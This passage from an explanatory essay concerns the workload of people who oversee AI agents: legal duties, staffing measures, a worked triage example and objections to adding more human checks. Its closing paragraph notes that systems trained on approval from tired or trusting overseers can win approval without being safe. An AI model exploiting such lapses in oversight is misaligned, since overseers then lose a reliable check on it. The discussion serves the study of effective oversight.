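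In occupational-health advice from January 2026, Shemtob and colleagues recommended that employers measure the work of supervising AI and include it in job descriptions. This would show employers how much reviewing engineers now do between other tasks. But if someone spends ten hours a week checking agents, adding that task to their contract won't reduce their workload unless the employer also removes other duties.

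### Which proposals lighten the load

The legal duties and the proposals affect overseers' workload in different ways.

| Effect on overseers | Measures |
|---|---|
| Less to do, or more time to do it | Fewer approval requests, automatic checks, enforced breaks, no output targets |
| The same work shared among more people | Shifts, a second reviewer, rotation between overseers, a duty to provide enough staff |
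| Someone becomes responsible | Appointing a competent overseer, requiring a human decision, separating roles, writing oversight into a job description |
| More to do | Recording one's own view first, planted errors, practice without AI |

Most of the AI Act's requirements for employers make someone responsible. This has some value, because a team may catch nothing if everyone assumes a colleague has checked. But a named overseer with too many cases takes on more blame without getting more time, much like the lone operator in Uber's test car. The Platform Work Directive's duty to provide enough staff is the main legal requirement that could spread the work, once countries implement it.

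The row a measure belongs in can also depend on how it is carried out. A break reduces demand only if requests stop or someone else answers them. Otherwise the overseer returns to a longer queue. Adding a second reviewer shares the work if each person takes half the cases, but doubles the total work if both read every case.

### Is more checking the wrong remedy?

Adding more human checks is open to serious objections. Each check takes attention from the others, tired people approve what they have not read, and their signatures make an unsafe system look supervised. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a 2025 paper on mistaken assumptions about overseers. Experiments on complacency and loafing give good reason to doubt the simplest of these assumptions, that a person who is present and responsible will notice when something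 goes wrong. On this view, a company should spend its money on systems that fail less often and on technical blocks that stop the worst failures.

Much of this is compatible with better staffing. The Swedish breast-screening trial used AI to cut readings by almost half, and radiologists found more cancers. In an invented example, an engineer has 50 minutes a day to check an agent's 200 requests. That allows 15 seconds each, and at that speed the engineer catches half of the harmful ones. If fixed rules let 150 low-risk requests through, the engineer can spend a full minute on each of the other 50 and catches 90 percent of the harmful ones among them. Checking fewer requests then catches more harmful ones overall, as long as more than five-ninths (about 56 percent) of all harmful requests are among those 50. Whether that holds depends on how well the rules sort requests, which a company can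 test on past records.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three other objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and that the harm to their abilities is modest. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise over the course of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This reply does not depend on their preliminary evidence of lasting decline, since practice alone did not eliminate complacency with older automation.

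Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records of what the agent did will solve the problem, and several of their proposals are tools of this kind. But explanations can be wrong, can make people trust an agent too much, and take time to read. Anthropic's engineers already had far more text from their agents than they could read. A better summary would help them if somebody occasionally checked it against the full record.

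The most ambitious objection is that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that current rules require oversight anyway. The legal point is weak, since lawmakers can change a rule that has lost its purpose. Their stronger reply is that if developers train and judge systems partly by people's approval, and those people are too tired or too trusting to notice faults, high approval is poor evidence that the systems are safe. Developers would first have to check the approvals against an independent measure, such as how many planted errors the same people catch.
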